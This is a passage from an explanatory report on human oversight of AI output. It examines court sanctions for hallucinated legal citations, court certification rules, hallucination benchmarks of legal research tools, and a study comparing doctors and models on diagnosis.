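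They define it as a deliberate activity, so an organisation must assign it to particular people and train them for it. They judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a signature on a form is not enough. They distinguish three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, where the person must spot inadequate outputs that the system presents as normal. The most demanding is synergy, where the person corrects wrong outputs and trusts right ones reliably enough that the pair outperforms either alone. An organisation that prepares its staff only for handover should not expect them to detect errors.

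Gaube and colleagues also argue that oversight usually needs several layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy across many cases, and a compliance officer can order the hospital to have the model retrained. The second and third layers matter because some faults are visible only across many cases. A reviewer who sees one refused loan at a time may find each refusal reasonable and never notice that the model refuses one group far more often than another.

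The framework includes a template for recording who oversees what, which would give an inspector more to examine than a job title and a training certificate. But it does not include a trial showing that oversight designed this way catches more errors, and Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight "are yet to be understood". They treat this as a research problem to work on while organisations continue to deploy AI. Green would treat it as a reason for an agency to wait until it had evidence for its own system.

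## Court filings: lawyers who did not check the citations

Lawyers meet the conditions that Anthropic sets for a reviewer. They are trained and licensed, they can change any sentence before it reaches a judge, and they are personally responsible for what they sign. Their duty to check citations is far older than language models. Court filings therefore show how review before filing works when a qualified person has the authority and a strong reason to do it.

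### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hurt his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that Mata had filed it too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for rulings against this argument. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the resulting brief without reading the cases it cited, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

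Schwartz did ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and got the reply that it existed and was in the standard legal databases. This reply was not evidence that the case existed, because it came from the same model that had supplied the case.

Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases that Mata's lawyers had cited. Judge Kevin Castel ordered copies, and Mata's lawyers filed the text of the rulings, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, quotes his finding of bad faith based on "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". The software vendor Cognetryx describes *Mata* as the first widely reported case of its kind.

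### What the Charlotin database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about hallucinated material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 decisions worldwide, of which 1,492 were American. By Vaquill's count, 885 of the American entries involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers.

Charlotin includes a decision if the court does more than mention the use of AI in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material. With some exceptions, an opponent's allegation is not enough. Most entries concern fake citations, but others concern false quotations or misdescribed rulings.

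An entry in the database does not necessarily mean that a court punished someone. Twenty-one of the 50 decisions listed from 9 to 23 January 2026 resulted in a warning. Vaquill found that courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The database also records monetary amounts, which include awards of the other side's legal fees. The median was $3,000 among the 158 entries with an amount above $1.

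The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it records only the fake citations that someone noticed and a court then wrote about. It leaves out those that nobody noticed and those that lawyers removed before filing. Without a count of the removed citations, nobody can calculate what share of fakes lawyers catch. A lawyer who deletes nine fake cases but misses the tenth appears in the database in the same way as one who checked nothing.

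Nobody knows how many filings involve AI. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an attempt by Stanford researchers to estimate this from 127,518 civil complaints in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. In Santa Clara County, the estimated share of lawyers' complaints showing signs of AI assistance rose from about 5% in 2024 to about a third in 2026. With growth like that, the number of bad filings could rise even if each lawyer who used AI became more careful. But the estimate covers complaints, which open a lawsuit, and fake cases are more of a problem in the briefs lawyers file to argue it.

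Invented citations predate AI. Carolyn Elefant, a lawyer whose comments the Fifth Circuit (2024) published, pointed to a 1972 Supreme Court footnote about a prisoner who wrote legal papers for others. When he ran out of real authorities, he made some up, including *Aesop v. Fables*, and other prisoners began to cite them.

### Whether the number of cases is falling

*10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, ABA Journal, November 2026) reports that Charlotin found a worldwide decrease in 2026, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. But Vaquill's count of American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in the part of 2026 up to October. The 2026 figure is about 1.3 a day, more than twice the 2025 pace.

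The growth of the database as a whole has not obviously slowed. It held 376 decisions when Paoli (2025) wrote about it for Fortune in September 2025, and 912 in late January 2026. By early June, TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) put the total at 1,545. Charlotin added a little under five decisions a day from January to June, and about five a day from June to October. These rates are based on when he added decisions rather than when courts made them, so decisions could still have become rarer if many of the later additions were old ones.

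The two claims also cover different groups. Self-represented people account for most of the American entries, so a fall among them could outweigh a rise among lawyers. The period also matters, because the 2026 total could exceed the 2025 total even if the monthly number peaked in the spring and has dropped since.

Decisions also lag behind the filings they concern. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a federal magistrate judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions over a brief from the previous year. Many of the 2026 decisions must concern filings from 2025. If lawyers began checking more carefully this summer, the database might not show it until 2027.

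The rise among American lawyers is better supported than the worldwide decrease, because anyone can repeat the count from Charlotin's file. Henderson states the decrease in one sentence, without figures or a comparison period. A recent fall in new fake citations is plausible because models have become much more accurate, but the number of decisions cannot yet confirm it.

### Cheap checks and costly ones

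A lawyer can check in a minute or so whether a case exists, but that check won't catch a real case that doesn't support the argument. To catch that, the lawyer has to read the case, and sometimes also later cases that changed its effect.

| Check | What it takes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Looking it up in a legal database | False quotations from real cases |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Searching the decision for the words | False descriptions without quotation marks |
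| Does the case support the claim? | Reading the decision | Important cases that the brief leaves out |
| Has the brief left out contrary cases? | Researching the question afresh | Little, but it repeats much of the work AI was meant to save |

In an invented example, a brief cites 30 cases, each of which takes one minute to look up and 15 minutes to read. Looking them all up takes half an hour, and reading them takes seven and a half hours. At $400 an hour, the reading costs $3,000, which happens to equal the median amount in Vaquill's count. A lawyer who thinks only of fines and expects usually to escape notice would skip the reading. Most lawyers do not think that way, partly because a suspension or a damaged reputation would do them far more harm.

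In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. According to Vaquill, she named the legal research services Casetext and vLex among her sources, and the court did not determine where the errors came from. It did not need to, because lawyers must check their citations regardless of the source.

The lawyer in *United States v. Farris*, a Sixth Circuit case from April 2026, admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. The court warned that the risk of errors remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers". Such tools retrieve real documents before answering, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites measured hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Because these tools are more likely to cite real cases, checking only that a case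 exists will probably catch a smaller share of their errors.

A law firm could not solve the problem by banning ChatGPT. Only 117 of the 587 entries involving American lawyers list a tool. About 57 of those list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product made for lawyers.

### Corrections that kept the false law

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, lawyers deleted fake cases from their filing but kept the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. Vaquill reports that the court refused to treat this as a correction and called it a coverup. The financial penalties and fees totaled $110,204.38, the largest amount in the database for an American case involving a lawyer.

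The error in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, was harder to spot because the cited cases were real. In January 2026 the defendants told the judge that the plaintiffs' brief contained made-up quotations and rules of law that did not appear in the cited cases. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Richard Rollo, admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations. According to Brinsa, Rollo's corrected version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

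Removing the quotation marks made the false statements harder to find, because a reader can check a quotation by searching the decision for it but has to read the case to catch a false paraphrase.

Rollo was well prepared to prevent the error. He chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 of its employees had completed training in AI ethics. Rollo gave the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or rechecking their work. In his first letter to the court, he blamed an oversight in the paralegal's check.

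Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself. She did not hold the firm jointly responsible, because she regarded its safeguards as exceptional circumstances. This resembles the outcome Ben Green warned about, in which an oversight policy protects the institution even when it fails to catch the error. The comparison is imperfect, because Rollo had the skill and authority to check the citations and later accepted full responsibility. Still, if having a policy protects a firm from liability, the firm has less reason to find out whether anyone follows it.

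The other side found the errors in both *Mata* and *Leiske*. Courts have an advantage that most high-stakes uses lack, because an opponent gains from finding mistakes and is trained to look for them. But opponents sometimes miss them. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that opposing counsel in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone*, a Colorado appeal, did not alert the court to hallucinated citations. The firm advises lawyers to check that the cases the other side cites exist and support its claims. When both parties represent themselves, the judge may be the only person able to make these checks.

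Many sanctions depend as much on what the lawyer does after someone finds the error as on the failure to check. In *Fletcher*, the court said it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had taken responsibility and been more forthcoming. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche*, when it fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. In a 2023 case, a Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing, said nothing, and then falsely blamed an intern.

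Treating lawyers leniently when they promptly admit errors encourages them to correct those errors before a judge relies on them. But it does little to make lawyers check their citations before filing, which is the purpose of prior review.

### Why one appeals court adopted a certificate and another refused

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from six states including Colorado and Utah, adopted a certification rule for AI use in court filings on 20 November 2026. It is the first federal appeals court with such a rule, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), a Russian legal news report that draws on Reuters, lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI but must certify that a human has verified the filing. The person must confirm that every authority exists, that quotations and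 citations are accurate, and, in the check that takes the most work, that the decisions support the arguments.

If a filing breaks the rule, the court can disregard an argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose fines, start disciplinary proceedings against lawyers and award the other side its costs. It may penalise the lawyer, the client or both. A client could therefore lose an argument because of a citation they had no means of checking.

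The Fifth Circuit had proposed a similar rule in November 2023. It would have required filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed all the generated text for accuracy and approved it. The court dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected. The lawyers gave their reasons in published comments, but the court may not have shared all of them.

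Several commenters said lawyers already had a duty to check their citations. Brian King, a New Orleans lawyer, wrote that careless lawyers could always have pasted outdated or nonexistent authorities from the internet into a brief. He compared AI rules to pet rocks and fidget spinners. Joshua Cottle pointed to Rule 11, under which lawyers vouch for a filing by signing it, and attached a version of his argument he had written with ChatGPT's help. Rule 11 applies in federal trial courts, but appeals courts have their own powers to punish careless filings.

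Elefant objected that lawyers may be unable to tell whether a tool uses generative AI, as she found with the Casetext search feature she had used to prepare her comments. She also feared that a duty to disclose AI use might lead courts to demand lawyers' prompts, which reveal how they are preparing a case. Her first objection is stronger now, because a lawyer in late 2026 would struggle to find research software without AI.

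Others thought the proposal too weak. Gary Sasso, the head of the law firm Carlton Fields, complained that a firm could comply by having ChatGPT write a brief and a first-year lawyer check the citations, without anyone looking for contrary rulings or better arguments. Sasso's firm had banned generative AI from its legal work. A colleague suggested replacing "human" in the proposal with the lead lawyer who signs the document, which would have covered what went wrong in *Leiske*.

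Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, and Maura Grossman, a professor at the University of Waterloo, proposed a requirement that does not mention AI. Everyone would have to certify that they had reviewed all citations and legal analysis for accuracy. This was probably the best of the suggestions, because it avoids the question of which tools count as AI and covers false citations from any source.

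The Tenth Circuit received only a few comments on its own draft. Its clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged to Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings. But he said the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings from people who had not checked them, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026).

### What a certificate adds to the existing duty

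The Tenth Circuit was already punishing unchecked filings. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, in which the court ordered a lawyer to pay $1,000 towards the airline's legal costs and sent its order to the lawyer's regulators in Maryland. Judge Hartz called it a fundamental duty to confirm that cited cases exist, support the argument and match their quotations. In *Moore v. City of Del City*, the Tenth Circuit (2025) rejected an appeal by a woman representing herself and gave her misuse of AI as an alternative ground for dismissal. The court's disciplinary plan also allowed it to reprimand, fine, suspend or disbar lawyers.

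A certificate is most useful to people without a lawyer. They make up about three-fifths of the American entries, and many have never heard of the duty to check a citation. If the form lists the checks, they can see what to do before they file, although some will lack access to a legal database or the skill to interpret a ruling.

The case for requiring a certificate is weaker for lawyers. Rollo knew the duty, taught others about AI and had already vouched for the brief by signing it, so he might have signed a certificate just as readily. A certificate could still have helped if it had made him confirm separately that someone had read each case, and it would have made his breach of duty easier to prove. But lawyers who file often could come to sign the same wording out of habit.

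Some trial courts have more experience with certificates. Since December 2025, the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) has required every filing before one judge to include a certificate signed by everyone who helped draft the filing, whether or not they used AI. That same month, the Eastern District of Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit, extended its verification rule from self-represented people to all litigants. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* quotes the court as having seen "an increasing number of filings" with unverified AI content.

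The Texas court's experience suggests that lawyers' general duties had not been enough, but it is not evidence that the court's special rule works. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes that the problem has continued despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training. It might have been worse without them. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* argues that AI-specific rules will become outdated and that lawyers need only follow the existing rules. Neither source compares courts that require certificates with courts that do not.

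The Tenth Circuit's rule makes such a comparison possible. Researchers could check every citation in a sample of briefs from before and after January 2027, and do the same in an appeals court that does not require a certificate. This would count errors that nobody noticed, which Charlotin's database leaves out. They would need to analyse briefs from lawyers and self-represented people separately, since the rule may affect only one group.

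In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit used a narrower version, requiring the offending firm to file certificates for two years. This limits the extra paperwork to lawyers who have already failed to check their citations, but it does nothing to prevent a first offence.

### Automated citation checking

For basic citation checks, software works better than a lawyer's certificate. A program can look up each citation in a database of decisions and flag any that it cannot find or whose name does not match. It can also search the text of a decision for a quotation. Neither task requires a language model's judgment, and the program applies the same check to every citation. It will raise some false alarms because databases do not contain every unpublished ruling.

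Charlotin sells a checker, Pelaikan, which also looks for misrepresented cases. In January 2026 a federal court in Kansas warned a self-represented man, Robby Mendez, without establishing whether his brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin reports that Pelaikan found at least two, along with several misrepresentations. The example shows that software can find errors a court has not identified, but it comes from the seller, and a buyer would still need to know how many errors the program misses and how many correct citations it flags.

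Checking whether a ruling supports the claim it is cited for is much harder to automate. A program has to interpret both the brief and the ruling, usually with a language model, which can misread the ruling just as the model that drafted the brief did. A second model may still catch many errors, especially when it can point to the passage that contradicts the brief. But its approval does not replace reading the cases, and a lawyer who sees 30 citations marked as supported may be less inclined to read them.

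Software that tries to detect AI-written text is of little help. When the Stanford researchers changed one detector's threshold, the share of sampled complaints it flagged as AI-written rose from roughly 10% to roughly 98%. Even with a perfect detector, a judge would not know whether the citations were true, since an AI-assisted brief can be accurate and a lawyer can misdescribe a case without using AI.

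It makes sense for software to check in every filing that the cited cases exist and the quotations are accurate, and for lawyers to spend their time on whether the cases support the argument. Courts could run the software check themselves when a document arrives, which would also help people who can't afford a legal database. A certificate would then be most useful if it named the person who had read the cases, because *Leiske* shows that a firm can delegate that reading without anyone finishing it.

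## Legal research tools: answers grounded in retrieved documents

Legal publishers own large collections of cases, and their AI research tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to base answers on passages from those collections. This makes lawyers less likely to cite an invented case, but an answer can still misstate a real case or rely on one that a later ruling overturned.

### One question, step by step

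In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, tested several of these tools. One of their questions was "When does the undue burden standard apply in abortion cases?" Under *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a 1992 decision, American states could not place an undue burden on abortion before a fetus was viable. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. A state abortion law now needs only a rational basis to survive a challenge under the federal Constitution. The question wrongly assumes that the undue burden standard still applies, and a good answer would start by correcting that.

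Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each court decision into passages, often a few hundred words long, and indexes them. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. Many tools also use an embedding model, which turns each passage into a long list of numbers so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Splitting a decision into passages can separate a statement from the facts that determine its legal force. A passage from *Casey* sets out the undue burden standard in the Supreme Court's own words but doesn't show that the Court abandoned the standard 30 years later. The collection can also contain text that isn't law. The judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached one of ChatGPT's fake cases to his ruling as an example. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, initially included the fake case's full text and added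 links to its citations. They replaced the text with an image within a few days.

Publishers can at least correct or update a collection quickly. JOLT Digest's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* explains that they can add new documents far more often than a developer can afford to retrain a model.

When a user asks a question, the tool turns it into numbers too and picks the passages whose numbers match most closely. This measures similarity of subject, which is a poor guide to legal authority. Three decades of rulings discuss undue burden, so a search could easily return mostly old ones. Similar wording can also mislead. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns defendants who were mistaken about the facts, its answer relied on a source about moral turpitude, an unrelated term.

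Sometimes a tool has to do legal reasoning before it can search well. One question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool, retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on the law of negligence.

The software then puts the question and the best passages into the model's prompt. The model still draws on its training, which may have included far more text applying an old rule than text showing that the rule no longer applies. Magesh and colleagues warn that the model may follow its training rather than the documents.

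The model can misread documents even when the tool retrieves the right ones. On the abortion question, Ask Practical Law AI cited three articles that all discussed the overruling, including one that mentioned it in the title. It still accepted the false premise and answered that the standard applies to state regulations before viability. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court held in *Robers v. United States*. In describing a case about the online game Second Life, it presented a promise by the defendant company as the court's own view.

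Citations should expose such errors, but they can also hide them. Lexis+ AI also treated the undue burden standard as current law and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. *Reynolds* describes the *Casey* standard, so a lawyer who clicked the link would have found apparent support for the answer.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing any case for it. The researchers suspect that the tool wrote its answer first, then added citations and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, the statements most likely to be false lacked citations, which made them harder to check.

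### The 2024 tests

Magesh and colleagues tested the three tools and GPT-4 between March and May 2024 and published the study in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. They used 202 questions, taking 40 word for word from existing sets and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they could not select the ones that made the tools look worst. Of the 202, 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam practice. Another 70 concerned law that varies by place or had changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise.

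The researchers graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid citations. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another person independently graded a sample of 48 answers and reached the same verdict 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of answers that were not incomplete |
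|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | about 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026). All three specialist tools hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it often failed to give a usable answer. When it did give one, the answer was wrong or badly sourced nearly half the time (last column).

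The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary. They also deliberately chose hard questions to test vendors' claims that retrieval had solved the problem, not to estimate how often a lawyer's ordinary query goes wrong. Thomson Reuters disputed the results and said its own tests had found a lower error rate. It had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, and granted it only after they released their first results.

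The tools failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers, and reasoning errors to 28%. For Westlaw, the figures were 20% and 61%. Better search would therefore have helped Lexis more than Westlaw, which often retrieved suitable documents but misinterpreted them. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis, so there was more that could be wrong and more for the lawyer to check.

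### What vendors promised, and whether the study is out of date

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". This claim was true only in the sense that each link led to a real document. Magesh and colleagues observe that, by that standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would be free of hallucinations. Casetext, now part of Thomson Reuters, went further and said that its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts".

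Damien Charlotin, who keeps the database of court decisions on hallucinated material, compared vendors' old web pages with their current ones in *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (LLRX, May 2026). LexisNexis had changed "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" in the title of a blog post, but the old phrase remains in the page's web address. One American lawyer had quoted the original promise to a court to explain why they relied on the tool, and was fined $3,500.

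Thomson Reuters wrote in 2023 that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Its *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) says only that professional tools can help reduce the risk, and leaves verification to people. Charlotin found that most vendors had overclaimed to some degree, but that the main ones had been more careful than he expected. He had thought he would find that vendors in general once guaranteed output without hallucinations and later withdrew the guarantee. He found little evidence that Harvey, one of the earliest companies in the field, had ever made such a guarantee.

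In the same article, Charlotin calls the Stanford study outdated and says it is foolish to cite it against vendors in 2026. He argues that current tools are much better and that the researchers acknowledged leaving out newer models and methods. He is right that the 17% to 33% range should not be used to describe today's products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the tests took place before LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and before Westlaw's current CoCounsel appeared in August 2025.

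Charlotin does not give a newer rate, however. The brief in *United States v. Farris*, which a lawyer's staff prepared with CoCounsel, attached false quotations to real cases. One brief can't show how common such errors are, but it shows that they did not end with the older products. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, a current rate is hard to establish partly because evaluations come out slowly while the tools change quickly, and because no two evaluations it surveyed measured the same task.

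### Specialist tools, ChatGPT and lawyers compared

The closest thing to a successor is the legal research edition of Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, collected 200 questions from American law firms and put them to three specialist tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and practising lawyers who could use anything except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing where each came from. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

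The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT searched the open web while the specialist tools used legal databases, so the test compared two kinds of grounding. ChatGPT's accuracy was 80%, the same as the average for the specialist tools, but the specialist tools scored six points higher for their sources.

These scores can't be compared with the 2024 hallucination rates, because answers could lose points for omissions as well as errors. Penalizing omissions probably lowered the scores of the lawyers, who wrote shorter answers. The test was also easier than real research in one respect, since each question specified which jurisdiction's law to search. Average scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

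Vals AI let vendors withdraw before publication, so its results could overstate how well the market as a whole performs. Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* reports that vLex withdrew and that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. The best recent comparison therefore leaves out the tools that American lawyers are most likely to have.

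### A randomised trial with law students

A person using a tool may correct its mistakes or fail to notice them, so a test of the tool alone can't show what happens when people work with it. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 127 law students completed six tasks, such as writing a legal memo or analysing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), each student did two tasks without AI, two with Vincent AI (a retrieval tool from vLex) and two with o1-preview (an OpenAI model that reasons before answering).

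LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports that Vincent AI improved the quality of students' work by 8% to 15% on four of the six tasks and reduced the time taken by 14% to 37% on five. The reasoning model o1-preview improved quality more, by 10% to 28%, and saved slightly less time. But the work students did with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations in total, compared with 3 with Vincent AI, which was about as many as with no AI.

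If every student finished every task, each condition produced 254 pieces of work, with one hallucination in about 85 pieces for Vincent AI and one in about 23 for o1-preview. These rates are far below those in the 2024 tests, but they are not directly comparable because the tasks were different and the students could correct or discard what the tool gave them.

The quality gains came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed. The trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because Vincent AI also supplied ready-made prompts and ran on a different model from the other tool. The participants were students, and both tools date from 2024. But the trial measured finished work, which is what a client or a court receives, and a grounded tool saved time without adding hallucinations to that work.

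### How faithfully models follow the documents they receive

Other researchers have built their own retrieval systems so that they can see every passage the model receives. They then measure closed-domain errors by checking whether those passages support each answer.

Every model tested in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) made fewer errors about laws and precedents when the prompt included the text of the relevant laws. A human expert checked every mention of a law or precedent in the models' essays. OpenAI's o3 got 35% of its mentions wrong when it worked without documents.

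The quality of the search also matters, although a bad search affects some models less than others. For *Legal RAG Bench*, Butler and Butler (2026) wrote 100 hard questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, each based on a passage in a manual for judges. They combined three embedding models with two language models and recorded how often the answers went beyond the retrieved passages.

| Embedding model used for search | Found the right passage | Unsupported answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro | Unsupported answers from GPT-5.2 |
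|---|---|---|---|
| Kanon 2 Embedder | 86% | 5% | 3% |
| Text Embedding 3 Large | 52% | 4% | 13% |
| Gemini Embedding 001 | 53% | 8% | 18% |

GPT-5.2 gave six times as many unsupported answers with Gemini Embedding 001 as with Kanon 2 Embedder. The difference was much smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Butler and Butler conclude that retrieval failures cause many of the errors people call hallucinations. Their data support this for GPT-5.2, but only weakly for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better retrieval made both models' answers more accurate, raising the average from 74% correct with Gemini Embedding 001 to 94% with Kanon 2 Embedder. Butler and Butler have a commercial interest in these results because their company, Isaacus, sells Kanon 2 Embedder. GPT-5.2 also graded all the answers, including its own.

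A low error rate per statement can still leave many answers with an error. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) split answers about European data protection law (the GDPR) into individual claims. With keyword search and GPT-5, only 1.5% of the claims lacked support. But the average answer contained about 18 claims, and 20% of the answers had at least one unsupported claim. That is close to the 24% expected if each of 18 claims independently had a 1.5% chance of being unsupported (1 − 0.985¹⁸).

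Across the study's eight systems, the share of answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 8% to 48%. A small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the worst results. The study's separate figures for claims that contradict the evidence are less reliable, because several are higher than the figures for all unsupported claims, which should include contradictions by the paper's definition.

Even a perfect search would not remove these errors. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 532 questions about Canadian case law. When the models had to rely on a search, 23% to 29% of their claims lacked support in the documents. When the researchers restricted the search to the cases that experts had used for their own answers, 20% to 25% still lacked support.

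Many of those claims were harmless. Zhao and colleagues examined 25 unsupported claims from the best model in each condition. With the experts' cases, 58% were real hallucinations, such as a misapplied legal test or "may not" in place of "shall not", compared with 40% with ordinary search. The rest were valid background, or summaries too far from the original wording for the automatic grader to match. They therefore put the true hallucination rate between 8% and 29%. Two of their three models were small enough to run on modest hardware, and the third was Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger models should do better.

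### What faithfulness tests leave out

An answer that applied the undue burden standard based on a passage from *Casey* would pass a faithfulness test but would be bad legal advice. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should instead ask whether the cited authority permits the claim, given the jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. Magesh and colleagues graded answers in much this way, which is one reason they found higher hallucination rates than a pure faithfulness test would have.

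These tests also tend to miss omissions. If a search returns four rulings for the tenant and misses the one for the landlord, every sentence of the answer may be supported even though the tenant may lose. Searches missed many relevant cases in the Canadian study, where the best method placed 46% of the experts' chosen cases in its top ten results and keyword search placed 19%. When experts reviewed the results for 30 of the questions, they judged some of the other retrieved cases relevant too, but counting those cases lowered the share of relevant cases that most methods had found.

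Results differ on how well legal research tools handle questions with false premises. In the 2024 tests, the tools were more accurate on these questions than on any other kind. Das and colleagues found them among the hardest. On questions written by a legal expert, the share of false-premise answers with an unsupported claim ranged from 6.5% to 55%. The difference may come from the questions and the grading. One of the 2024 questions asked for a case in which a pedestrian was guilty of theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels, and a tool could get credit for replying that it had found nothing relevant. A subtler question from Das and colleagues asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of its actual requirements sound similar.

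People without a lawyer are likely to make subtle mistakes of this kind. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that people representing themselves, who often describe their problem in everyday terms or repeat popular misconceptions, may get more hallucinations than lawyers do. The paper describes the most worrying result as a model that accepts the mistaken premise and builds its answer on it. The person would then receive real citations for a legal claim they do not have.

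### When grounding is enough by itself

Grounded answers can be used without a separate reviewer if the answer is in a complete and current collection, the search reliably finds it, and the reader can quickly check the cited passage. These conditions usually hold when an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers. The current staff handbook contains the whole answer, a search for "parental leave" finds it, and the employee can read the cited sentence in a few seconds.

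The abortion question does not meet these conditions, though it looks just as simple. The collection contains *Dobbs*, but the search may rank older rulings above it, and reading the cited case will not reveal that a later one overruled it. A lawyer can look for a warning flag in the database, but a member of the public may not know that such flags exist. Questions with a negative answer are also a problem. If no court has decided a point, there is no passage to cite, and the reader can't tell whether no ruling exists or the search failed to find one.

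Checking a tool's results can also take longer than doing the research without it. In the Canadian study, law students and a paralegal took two to three hours to research and answer a batch of eight questions, or roughly 15 to 23 minutes per question. Experts later needed more than an hour per question to judge whether the documents retrieved by several search systems were relevant. Zhao and colleagues had expected the checking to be faster. This was not a controlled comparison, and a lawyer would normally check the results of only one system. But where checking is this slow, a lawyer gains more by using the tool to find the first few cases and then doing the reading than by asking it for a finished answer.

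## Medical diagnosis: doctors and models checking each other

Doctors often can't check a model's diagnosis as conclusively as a lawyer can check a citation by looking up the case, because the symptoms may fit several illnesses and a decisive test may take days. They have to rely on their own judgement instead. Most recent experiments find that models help doctors make better diagnoses, but there is much less evidence that doctors improve on the diagnoses a good model would make alone.

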